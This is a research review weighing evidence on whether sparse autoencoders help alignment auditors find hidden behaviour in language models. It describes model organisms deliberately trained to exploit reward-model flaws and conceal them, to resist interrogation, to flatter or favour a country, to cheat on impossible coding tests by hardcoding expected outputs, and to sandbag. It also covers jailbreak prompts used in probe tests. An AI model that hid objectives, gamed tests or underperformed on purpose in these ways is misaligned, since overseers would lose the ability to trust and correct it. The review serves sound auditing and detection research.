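# Evidence on whether sparse autoencoders help with alignment auditing

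## What sparse autoencoders do and what an audit asks of them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into a very large number of parts, which people can often label by what they represent, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours, such as flattering its users or quietly favouring one country's interests. Auditors took an interest in SAEs because, if a model's internals could be indexed by such labels, they could look up "deception" and see where it occurs.

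That hope dates from the early work on SAEs for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) described an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety, in which a complete list of everything a model represents would guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone. Auditors have only long, incomplete lists with labels of uneven quality, and the practical question is whether these help a person or an AI agent find and explain dangerous behaviour.

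### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations, which can be written as a vector x with n entries. An auditor learns little from reading the entries one at a time, because a single neuron tends to encode many concepts at once, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in the primer on SAEs in *Position*. Concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations, meaning particular mixtures of the entries, and nobody knows beforehand which mixtures to look at.

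An SAE searches for these directions without any labelled data. It relies on a simple observation about text: a whole library touches on a huge number of concepts, but one sentence touches on few. So the designer gives the SAE many more units than x has entries, and then forces nearly all of them to be zero on any given token. Each unit is a latent. (Many papers call it a "feature". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer "latent", because "feature" is also the word for the concept that the model itself supposedly represents.)

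The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector into latent values:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one latent. The encoder multiplies that row with x, adds an offset from b_enc, and the ReLU function replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents:

x' = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its value in z, plus a constant offset b_dec. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

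‖x − x'‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector and the right-hand term is the sum of the latent values, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ buys sparser latents at the price of a worse copy. Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. If the latents turn out to be readable, that is a welcome by-product, and somebody has to check it afterwards.

### A toy example

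In a small example, a model has two numbers per token and its SAE has three latents that already have labels. To keep the arithmetic short, each encoder row equals its latent's decoder direction, every entry of b_enc is −0.1, and b_dec is zero. On one token, the activation vector is x = (−1.1, 1.8).

| Latent | Label | Direction | Row times x | After the offset | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooking | (1, 0) | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0 |
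| 2 | flattery | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | contracts | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.78 | −0.88 | 0 |

Only "flattery" is nonzero after the ReLU. The decoder returns x' = 2.0 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), which misses x by (0.1, 0.2). The squared error is 0.05. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.4, for a total of 0.45. The autoencoder has replaced two numbers that a reader couldn't interpret with one labeled number and a small unlabeled error.

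The example also shows how the penalty makes latent values too low, a known defect that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A value of 2.1 for the flattery latent would rebuild x slightly better, with an error of 0.04, but the penalty would rise to 0.42 and the total to 0.46, so training settles on the lower value. Newer designs avoid shrinkage. The TopK design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the K largest latents, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, zeroes every latent below a learned threshold and penalises how many latents are active instead of how large they are. In all of these designs, a sparser description is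 less faithful for a fixed number of latents.

Real SAEs are far bigger. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with between about 16,000 and a million latents, of which they aim to have between 10 and 150 active on a token. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Even a large SAE can be incomplete. Some latents are "dead" and never activate, and McDougall and colleagues say it is an open problem how much an SAE misses and how much that matters. If an auditor finds no active latent for deception, that is weak evidence that the model is not deceiving anyone, because the SAE may lack such a latent.

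### Where the labels come from

After training, a latent has an index number but no label. To label it by hand, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, point out that this is infeasible for millions of latents, and they built a pipeline that uses a language model instead. In the usual method, a language model receives texts that activate the latent and texts that don't, and proposes a label. A language model then receives the label and a new mixture of texts and predicts which ones activate the latent, and the label's score is the share of correct predictions.

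Checking a latent's label costs more than generating it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents, $45 of it for scoring. At that rate, a million latents would cost over $90,000. Many auditors will instead use ready-made labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, writes the default labels there.

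Labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored highly. Labels can also be too narrow, because one latent may respond to several unrelated patterns. *SAGE* (2025) criticizes the common single-pass method for overlooking this and for not testing explanations empirically.

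A label usually describes the text that activates a latent rather than the latent's effect on what the model writes next. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025) shows a latent that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. Such a latent could plausibly be active both when a model writes a scam and when it warns someone about one. Paulo and colleagues address this gap with an intervention-based score, which tests whether people or models can make sense of how changing the latent affects the output. As McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, there is still no agreed measure of how good an SAE or its latents are.

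### What an auditor does with latents

When a model gives a suspicious reply, the auditor can run the reply through the model again, encode the activations with the SAE and list the strongest latents on each token. With 100 active latents per token, a 200-token reply yields 20,000 entries, most of them about grammar, topic and format. Tools for AI auditors therefore filter heavily. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models for testing audit methods, includes an SAE tool that takes the top 50 latents at each token position over 50 generic prompts. A language model then discards the positions where the latents have no common theme.

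An auditor can also start by searching the latents' labels for words like "concealment" or "sabotage", then look for prompts that activate the matching latents. This only works for problems the auditor thought to search for.

In steering, the auditor changes the activations instead of only reading them, adding or subtracting a multiple of a latent's direction while the model runs and observing how the output changes. In the toy example, subtracting 2.0 times the flattery direction leaves only the unlabelled remainder (0.1, 0.2). Google DeepMind gives an example of adding directions, in which switching on a set of "pirate" latents changes a model's answer from disclaiming any personal preferences to expressing a liking for plunder. If adding a direction produces a behaviour and subtracting it suppresses the behaviour, the auditor has causal evidence, which a list of active latents cannot provide.

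None of these uses requires an SAE. A researcher can build a steering direction by subtracting the activations on dishonest replies from those on honest ones. Another option is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries of x and converts it into a probability that some concept is present. Fitting the weights on labelled examples takes little compute, but somebody has to choose the concept first. Model diffing compares a model before and after further training to find what changed inside it. An SAE can help by showing which latents became more active on the same prompts, but simpler comparisons of the activations are also possible.

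SAEs, probes and steering are white-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activations, so the auditor needs access to those activations. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is ordinary conversation. Another is prefilling, where the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

### Three different jobs

The word "auditing" covers at least three jobs, and an SAE might be good at one and useless at another.

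**Finding an unknown problem.** The auditor suspects that something may be wrong with a model but doesn't know what. To test a tool on this task, researchers build a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a known problem. In an auditing game, one team plants the behaviour and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to hide an objective. Success is easy to score because the answer is known, but planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise in real models, as Anthropic concedes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

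**Detecting a known problem.** The auditor knows exactly what to look for, such as requests with harmful intent, and wants to detect it reliably. The evidence is accuracy on labelled data, and the natural comparison is with a linear probe, as in a probing study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

In some audits, the model has already misbehaved and the auditor wants to know why. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), for example, examines latents that its researchers named "misaligned persona". The evidence for this use comes from case studies, which are most convincing when steering confirms that a latent influences the behaviour.

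Peng and colleagues draw a related distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones, and argue that SAEs are much better suited to discovery. Part of their reasoning applies well to audits. A latent that is active on only half the relevant texts would make a bad detector, but it can still give an auditor the right idea, which the auditor can then test without the SAE. However, their category of discovery includes both explaining a known failure and searching for unknown ones, which an auditor should keep separate. To explain a known failure, an auditor can look for latents that distinguish the bad replies from good ones, but an auditor searching for unknown failures has no bad replies to start from. Explaining a failure with a latent therefore doesn't prove that anyone would have noticed that latent before the failure was known.

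### Uplift

The sensible standard for all three jobs is uplift, meaning how much better an auditor does with a tool than without it. Anthropic tests a tool by having many copies of an AI auditor attempt the same investigation, some with the tool and some without. The tool is useful if access to it raises the average performance. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise compare each tool with a default agent that can only chat with the model.

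How much a comparison shows about an SAE's usefulness depends on the baseline. Suppose an auditor finds the planted behaviour in 6 of 16 attempts with chat alone, in 8 with chat and an SAE, and in 10 with chat and a few automated prompting tricks. The increase from 6 to 8 doesn't establish that the SAE is worth using, and the fair test is whether adding it to the prompting tricks gets the auditor beyond 10. For detection, the baseline is a probe or a direct question to a language model. For explanation, it is whatever an investigator could learn from the model's outputs and training data, or from a simpler comparison of activations.

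The comparison should also include the cost of producing SAEs. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to produce its suite of SAEs and related tools for Gemma 3. Cost is a weaker objection for auditors of Gemma 3, who can now use the suite without paying for the training. An auditor of a new model with no published SAE would have to pay to train one.

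An active latent with a suggestive label falls well short of this standard. In the earlier example of the flattery latent at 2.0, the label may be wrong, or the user may have pasted in an essay about flattery. Even if the latent reflects the model's own conduct, the auditor has to pick it out from thousands of others, turn it into a specific hypothesis and test that hypothesis on the model's behaviour. Anthropic gives an example of an agent that did this. The agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often, then checked and confirmed it. To count that as uplift, one would also need to know how often the same agent finds this behaviour just by chatting with the model.

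## Tests on models with planted hidden behaviour

In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with a language model that had a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model scores a language model's replies during training, in imitation of human raters, and the language model learns to write whatever scores well, even if people don't want it. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit the flaws and to hide this. According to the AuditBench paper, three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

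The result counts in favour of SAEs, but it's hard to say how strongly, because auditors in the game also used other methods. Measuring the uplift from SAEs would require the same team to play with and without one, but a team can't play again once it has learned the answer. Anthropic adds that auditors vary in skill and there are too few experts to average out the differences.

The SAE also had an unusual advantage because Marks and colleagues had trained it on the planted documents. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and they tend to represent whatever recurs in its training texts. Many of these texts were about reward-model flaws, so some latents were likely to represent those flaws. A developer auditing its own model could gain a similar advantage by training an SAE on the model's training data, but an outside auditor with a ready-made SAE could not.

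### A replication with a ready-made SAE

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and released it for others to audit. The last stage of training taught the model to resist questioning. After that stage, an automated interrogator almost never got it to confess, even when the interrogator had been given the secret.

Two black-box methods that had sometimes exposed information about the original model's biases almost never did so on the Llama version either. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it may reveal more outside its usual role. This had worked in 1.2% of samples from the original model. In the other, the model continues a text that describes the assistant in the third person, which had worked in 11.4% of samples. Both rates were nearly zero on the Llama version.

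The researchers then tried an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They ran the model on prompts from its training set, added up each latent's activation at the marker that opens the model's turn, and examined the 20 strongest latents. One of them, number 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias by giving a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal points, recommending a film or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the planted documents. Because these habits look unrelated, a latent that links them would be a useful clue for an auditor.

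A blinded auditor might still have missed it. In the original Llama model, latent 30277 responds mainly to chemistry terms and other technical content, including some machine learning, so its label would probably not have mentioned reward models. The researchers also knew the secret when they went through the list, so they could recognise the pattern. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no auditing game and are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team. Their evidence is also correlational.

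Another group later elicited more information from this model without an SAE. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of add-on weights on hundreds of other models with known planted behaviours, so that a model with the add-on describes its own behaviour when asked. Across 100 questions, the Llama replica reported 16 of the 52 biases with the add-on, against 2 without it. But its answers never stated that it was optimising for reward-model scores. A latent like 30277 could in principle help reveal that objective, which underlies the biases.

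### An AI agent plays the same game

Unlike people, who can play only once, AI agents can play repeatedly because each new copy starts without the answer. Anthropic had an agent play the original game with access to chat, tools for analysing the training data, and interpretability tools that included SAE latents. The agent won 13% of the time. It often stuck with an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

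Anthropic calls interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, "key" to winning. This is a direct claim that the tools help, but it covers a group of interpretability tools and is based on one model with one secret. Semantic search is also unusually powerful in this game because the training documents explicitly describe the secret. The agent's scores may also be inflated, because Anthropic developed the agent on the same game used to test it. Anthropic took measures against overfitting but still warns that the results may be unrepresentative.

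### AuditBench

In 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a broader test, AuditBench, for which they planted 14 behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, are easy to notice. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

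The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. Transcript-trained models learned from sample conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, and document-trained models learned from invented texts that describe it as a fact about the model. To teach concealment, the researchers used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates replies with any confession removed, or KTO, which also uses replies that confess as examples of what to avoid. The document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training and about 2% after KTO.

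The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models.

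The SAE tool again used Goodfire's SAE for the ordinary Llama model, and listed latents from 50 generic prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed tokens whose latents had no common theme, as well as latents about grammar and other low-level patterns. The agent received only the resulting list, so it couldn't run the SAE on a suspicious reply or steer with a latent. AuditBench therefore tests only one of the ways an auditor might use an SAE.

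| Tools available to the agent | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and SAE latents | roughly 35–39% (estimate) |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues text without any chat format, and in user sampling it writes the user's messages. "Automated" means a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and the agent read all the results. Automation made a large difference. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three methods, it did no better than with chat alone.

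SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The table's estimate for the SAE tool is derived from the averages for the five white-box tools. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, these tools scored 6.7 points above chat on average, and on the transcript-trained counterparts they made almost no difference. On the two KTO groups, they scored 3.5 and 3.8 points below chat. These differences nearly cancel, so the five tools together averaged about 35.5%, the same as chat. Honesty steering lowered that average, and the other four tools must have averaged about 39%. Two of those four, activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and steering towards confession, were the strongest white-box tools. This puts the SAE tool somewhere in the mid to high thirties, at most a few points above chat and far below the automated black-box tools.

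These figures differ slightly from the ones Sheshadri and colleagues first published, in which chat alone scored about 37%. They later found a bug in the KTO training data that made some models write user messages at the end of their own replies, so they retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Shenoy and colleagues used the earlier run when they tested their introspection adapter on AuditBench. The adapter found the behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool.

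In AuditBench, the agent had either the SAE list or an automated black-box tool, never both, so the results don't rule out that SAEs find a few behaviours that the black-box tools miss.

### From a useful latent to the right answer

The strongest evidence for the SAE tool comes from a document-trained model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE list. The list contained latents about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask the model about AI policy until the bias showed. If the tool had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

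This is a real improvement over chat, but the agent didn't need the SAE to achieve it. It found the same behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either automated prefilling or automated text completion. The researchers also chose this case as a highlight from a large set of results, and they had tuned the SAE tool's filter on a group of 12 models that included this one. A behaviour that wasn't used in the tuning would have been a better test.

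In another case, the SAE list contained a relevant clue, but the agent still failed. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results, and to present this as a complete solution. One latent on the list was labelled as relating to input and output formats in competitive programming, a connection that an auditor who already knew about the cheating would see immediately. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

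Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool's output contains evidence of the behaviour, but the agent does no better with the tool than without it. They measured the gap by giving each tool's output to a language model without any investigation and checking whether the output held useful evidence. The gap arises partly because the agent receives a long list of latents without knowing which ones matter, and partly because recognising evidence for a known hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the hypothesis. It also occurs with tools other than SAEs. Agents misread plain-language summaries of conversations in which a model grew more and more enthusiastic, and reported flattery instead.

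*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compares SAEs with other white-box methods and with black-box methods on models that act on a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. The comparison has proper baselines, and the researchers applied the SAE at the same layer as the other white-box methods and tuned settings on separate validation data. But it is a static comparison rather than a blinded game, so a good score doesn't guarantee that an investigator who starts with no idea of the secret would find it.

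### How much depends on the tool

The SAE result in AuditBench comes from one tool, and tools of the same kind can perform very differently. Honesty steering was the worst tool in AuditBench, partly because steered models described faults that they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt this tool with a different steering method and new example pairs for computing the honesty direction. With the rebuilt tool, the agent found the behaviour in about 83–91% of runs on document-trained models, compared with 35–39% with the original tool and 42–44% without steering. Automated text completion performed about as well, at 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models.

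A better SAE tool might improve by as much. One obvious change is to let the agent choose the prompts and compare latents before and after the model's extra training, since many latents on the current list would be active in any Llama model. A more capable agent might also make better use of the list, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a tool's packaging may matter less as agents improve. This is still speculation, and the researchers had already filtered and tuned their SAE tool over several rounds, yet it gained little over chat.

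### How the models were trained

How the researchers planted and concealed a behaviour had a large effect on every tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment, but in only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO concealment. In the latter group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Much of automated text completion's lead comes from the document-trained models, which learned their behaviour from the kind of raw text that the tool prompts them to produce.

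White-box tools also did worse under KTO, which is surprising because KTO trained the models only to stop confessing in their outputs, not to evade SAEs or steering. The reason to look inside a model is that its activations may reveal something its outputs don't. Yet the modest average advantage that white-box tools had on document-trained models disappeared. If learning to conceal a behaviour in outputs also makes a model's internals less useful to an auditor, SAEs lose some of their appeal for the models where black-box tools fail.

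In other respects AuditBench may be too easy. Each model was trained narrowly on a single behaviour, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. That could be why latents about AI regulation appeared on unrelated prompts. A problem that arises gradually in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that their main results come from a single base model. Llama also had its own quirks, so an agent could fail for reporting a genuine problem that wasn't the planted one.

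A failed run isn't always the tool's fault, because no tool can reliably uncover a behaviour that seldom appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the ordinary Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Only 7 showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the ordinary model did, as the test required. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original Llama did, but that is a weaker requirement.

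AuditBench also has no clean models. The agent makes ten guesses about a model that always has a hidden behaviour, so its scores don't measure how often an SAE would lead an auditor to flag a harmless model. False alarms were a serious problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a blinded game where one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to tell them apart from benign ones. Its main findings concern black-box methods, linear probes and fine-tuning rather than SAEs. Probes did relatively well until the first team planted behaviours that triggered false positives. Fine-tuning was the most effective detection method because it restores abilities that a model has been holding back, but benign models sometimes improved by a similar amount.

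## Detecting a known harmful concept: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

An SAE is worth using to detect a known problem only if it beats a linear probe or at least adds something to it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the two at detecting harmful intent in user prompts. The team had invested heavily in SAEs but had no list of a model's "true" concepts to check them against. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with a task as hard as detecting a deceptive model, SAEs should already be useful on an easier one.

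The task concerns the user's intentions rather than the model's, because a prompt counted as harmful if it asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The study is therefore more relevant to monitoring a chatbot's users than to finding a model's hidden goals, but it still tests how well latents capture a concept that matters for safety.

### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

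A linear probe can put some weight on every entry of the activation vector, so it can learn incidental patterns in its training data along with the concept. In an early version of DeepMind's dataset, the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well on this dataset partly by detecting question marks, and then failed on harmful questions.

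Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to reduce this risk. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE represents each concept with one latent or a small group of them. A classifier limited to a few latents would then have to rely on the most important concepts, which should carry over to new kinds of prompt.

Such a classifier is called a k-sparse probe. It uses only k of the SAE's many thousands of latents and computes

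p = σ(w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k + b)

where z₁ to z_k are the values of the chosen latents, training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is harmful. An ordinary "dense" probe has the same form, with all n entries of x in place of the k latents. One way to choose the latents is to take the k whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless training prompts. Smith and colleagues also tried a regression that pushes most weights to zero and kept the latents that survived, with similar results.

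### How the probes did

The researchers read activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model from Google. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning they came from different sources. Some of these look toxic but are harmless.

To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. A jailbreak is text designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the out-of-distribution set. The team also made some alarming prompts innocuous by changing what the user wants done with the text. In training, the user might ask for a word count, and in the out-of-distribution set, the user might ask for the text to be repeated in capitals.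 A probe that had only learned to spot alarming words would misclassify these prompts as harmful.

The dense probe was almost perfect. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (random guessing gives 0.5). It also shows how much the AUROC dropped when the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x' instead of the original activations x.

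| | Training prompts | New prompts from the same sources | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop with the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop with the chat-finetuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A single latent did much worse than the dense probe and couldn't fit even the training set. Five latents closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data. These sparse probes were also nearly perfect on new prompts from the same sources. But they did distinctly worse out of distribution, while the dense probe still performed well, which is the opposite of what the team had predicted.

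The SAE may have done worse because it was trained on ordinary text rather than on conversations with the chat model, so the team finetuned it on chat data. This closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well as finetuning.

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x' can draw on every active latent at once, so the drop in its score can't be due to using too few latents. The drop suggests that the SAE leaves some information about harmful intent in the unlabelled remainder, x − x'. This hardly matters on familiar prompts, where other cues make up for the loss, but on unfamiliar ones the score falls from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe then ranks about one pair of prompts in twenty the wrong way round, instead of about one in a thousand. An auditor who reads only the list of latents could miss information that a linear probe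 finds in the same activations.

Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the sparse probes generalised worse, but they suspect several causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. The SAE may also have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Finally, an SAE may represent a misleading pattern, such as a question mark, as cleanly as a meaningful one. Making a probe sparse then wouldn't steer it toward the meaningful pattern, which would undermine the original prediction.

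The study is a weak comparison of the two methods because the dense probe scored 0.999, so the SAE could at best have matched it. It also covers only one concept in one model, though Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### More datasets and stronger baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs much more broadly in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one statement follows from another. They tested ordinary conditions and four difficult ones in which a few meaningful latents might help: very little training data, far more examples of one class than the other, wrong labels, and test data of a different kind from the training data.

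Their main baseline was logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, and they also tried four other standard classifiers. For most of the comparisons, they imagined a practitioner who trains every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data and uses it on test data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the options raised the test score. This is the kind of uplift that matters to an auditor, and measuring it this way avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

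With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes didn't improve the average score with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or the data has shifted, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those cases. The SAE probe had no advantage with wrong labels and often generalised worse to shifted data.

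A sensible label for an SAE latent can still mislead. In a task to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", a single latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64, because it isn't active on the French phrase. An auditor who relied on such a latent to monitor a multilingual model would miss cases that the label suggests it detects.

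Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier Anthropic result in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Anthropic's SAE probes used each latent's highest value across the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to Anthropic's method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. This comparison was unfair, though, because the baseline still used only the last token. After they added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

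Most of that apparent gain therefore came from reading more of the prompt, which doesn't require an SAE. The remaining wins may be real for particular datasets, but an auditor would need a way to identify those datasets in advance. Across eight newer SAE designs, performance showed a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

### What Google DeepMind concluded

Smith and colleagues decided to give lower priority to fundamental SAE research, which aims to understand and improve SAEs. They say the probing results alone wouldn't have been enough for this decision. They also cite other researchers' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and the small number of tasks on which an SAE had clearly beaten a good baseline. They speculate that the field has invested too much in SAEs.

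They kept SAEs as a tool and were most hopeful about exploratory debugging, in which a researcher tries to understand a strange failure without knowing what to look for. They did not conclude that SAEs are useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

In its own project, for example, the team discovered the problem with questions in its dataset because one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to be active on question marks. The team then cleaned the data, which presumably helped the dense probe generalise too, so in that respect the final scores understate what the SAE contributed.

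It's less clear that Smith and colleagues needed an SAE to find the dataset flaw. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and checking where it responded most strongly. Smith and colleagues think this would probably have worked for them too. The SAE does have practical advantages. Its ready-made labels make the search quicker, and its separate latents can reveal several flaws at once, whereas a single probe may show only the largest.

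The team has broadly kept to this view. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that the prediction about generalisation "by and large seems to have been false", though it still described SAEs as useful for discovery. It recommended starting with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and trying more complex ones only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

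Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research remains a lower priority and offers the SAEs as a tool for others. The release addresses some earlier complaints. Every SAE for a base model has a version finetuned for the chat model, and the training method is meant to reduce known defects in the latents. One suggested use is to analyse directions already found with supervised methods such as probes, which treats SAEs and supervised methods as complementary.

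### Searching for unknown problems

The main reply to these results is that detection is the wrong test for SAEs. Peng and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 paper first titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. SAEs lose on tasks where the researcher supplies the concept and succeed on tasks where the goal is to find it. In a later version of the paper, Peng and colleagues dropped the second half of the title and noted increasingly positive results with known concepts too.

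A poor detector can still be a useful auditing tool, but this doesn't show that SAEs are better than other discovery methods, and Peng and colleagues offer only thin evidence that they are. In their best comparison, an SAE-based method for finding what makes news headlines popular produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model or using topic models did. However, one of the paper's two lead authors also led that work, and studying headline popularity is quite different from auditing a misaligned model. Their other main example traces how a model plans a rhyme. Intervention experiments support it, but Peng and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler method.

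In a comment on Smith and colleagues' post, Sam Marks, who led the 2025 auditing game, described a case between the two, where an auditor can name the concept but can't get examples that isolate it. For instance, a model that answers from its own beliefs gives the same answers as one that answers from its user's beliefs whenever the user is right, so a probe trained on those answers can't separate them. Marks thinks interpretability can help more here than in the search for unknown problems. His practical example was removing gender bias from a classifier without gender labels, though he concedes that deleting certain words also worked well on that task.

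Two later studies do compare SAEs with other methods on discovery. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its SAE latents were active. To compare two models, they looked for latents that were active on more of one model's replies than the other's. Asking a language model to compare the replies found smaller differences and cost two to eight times as much.

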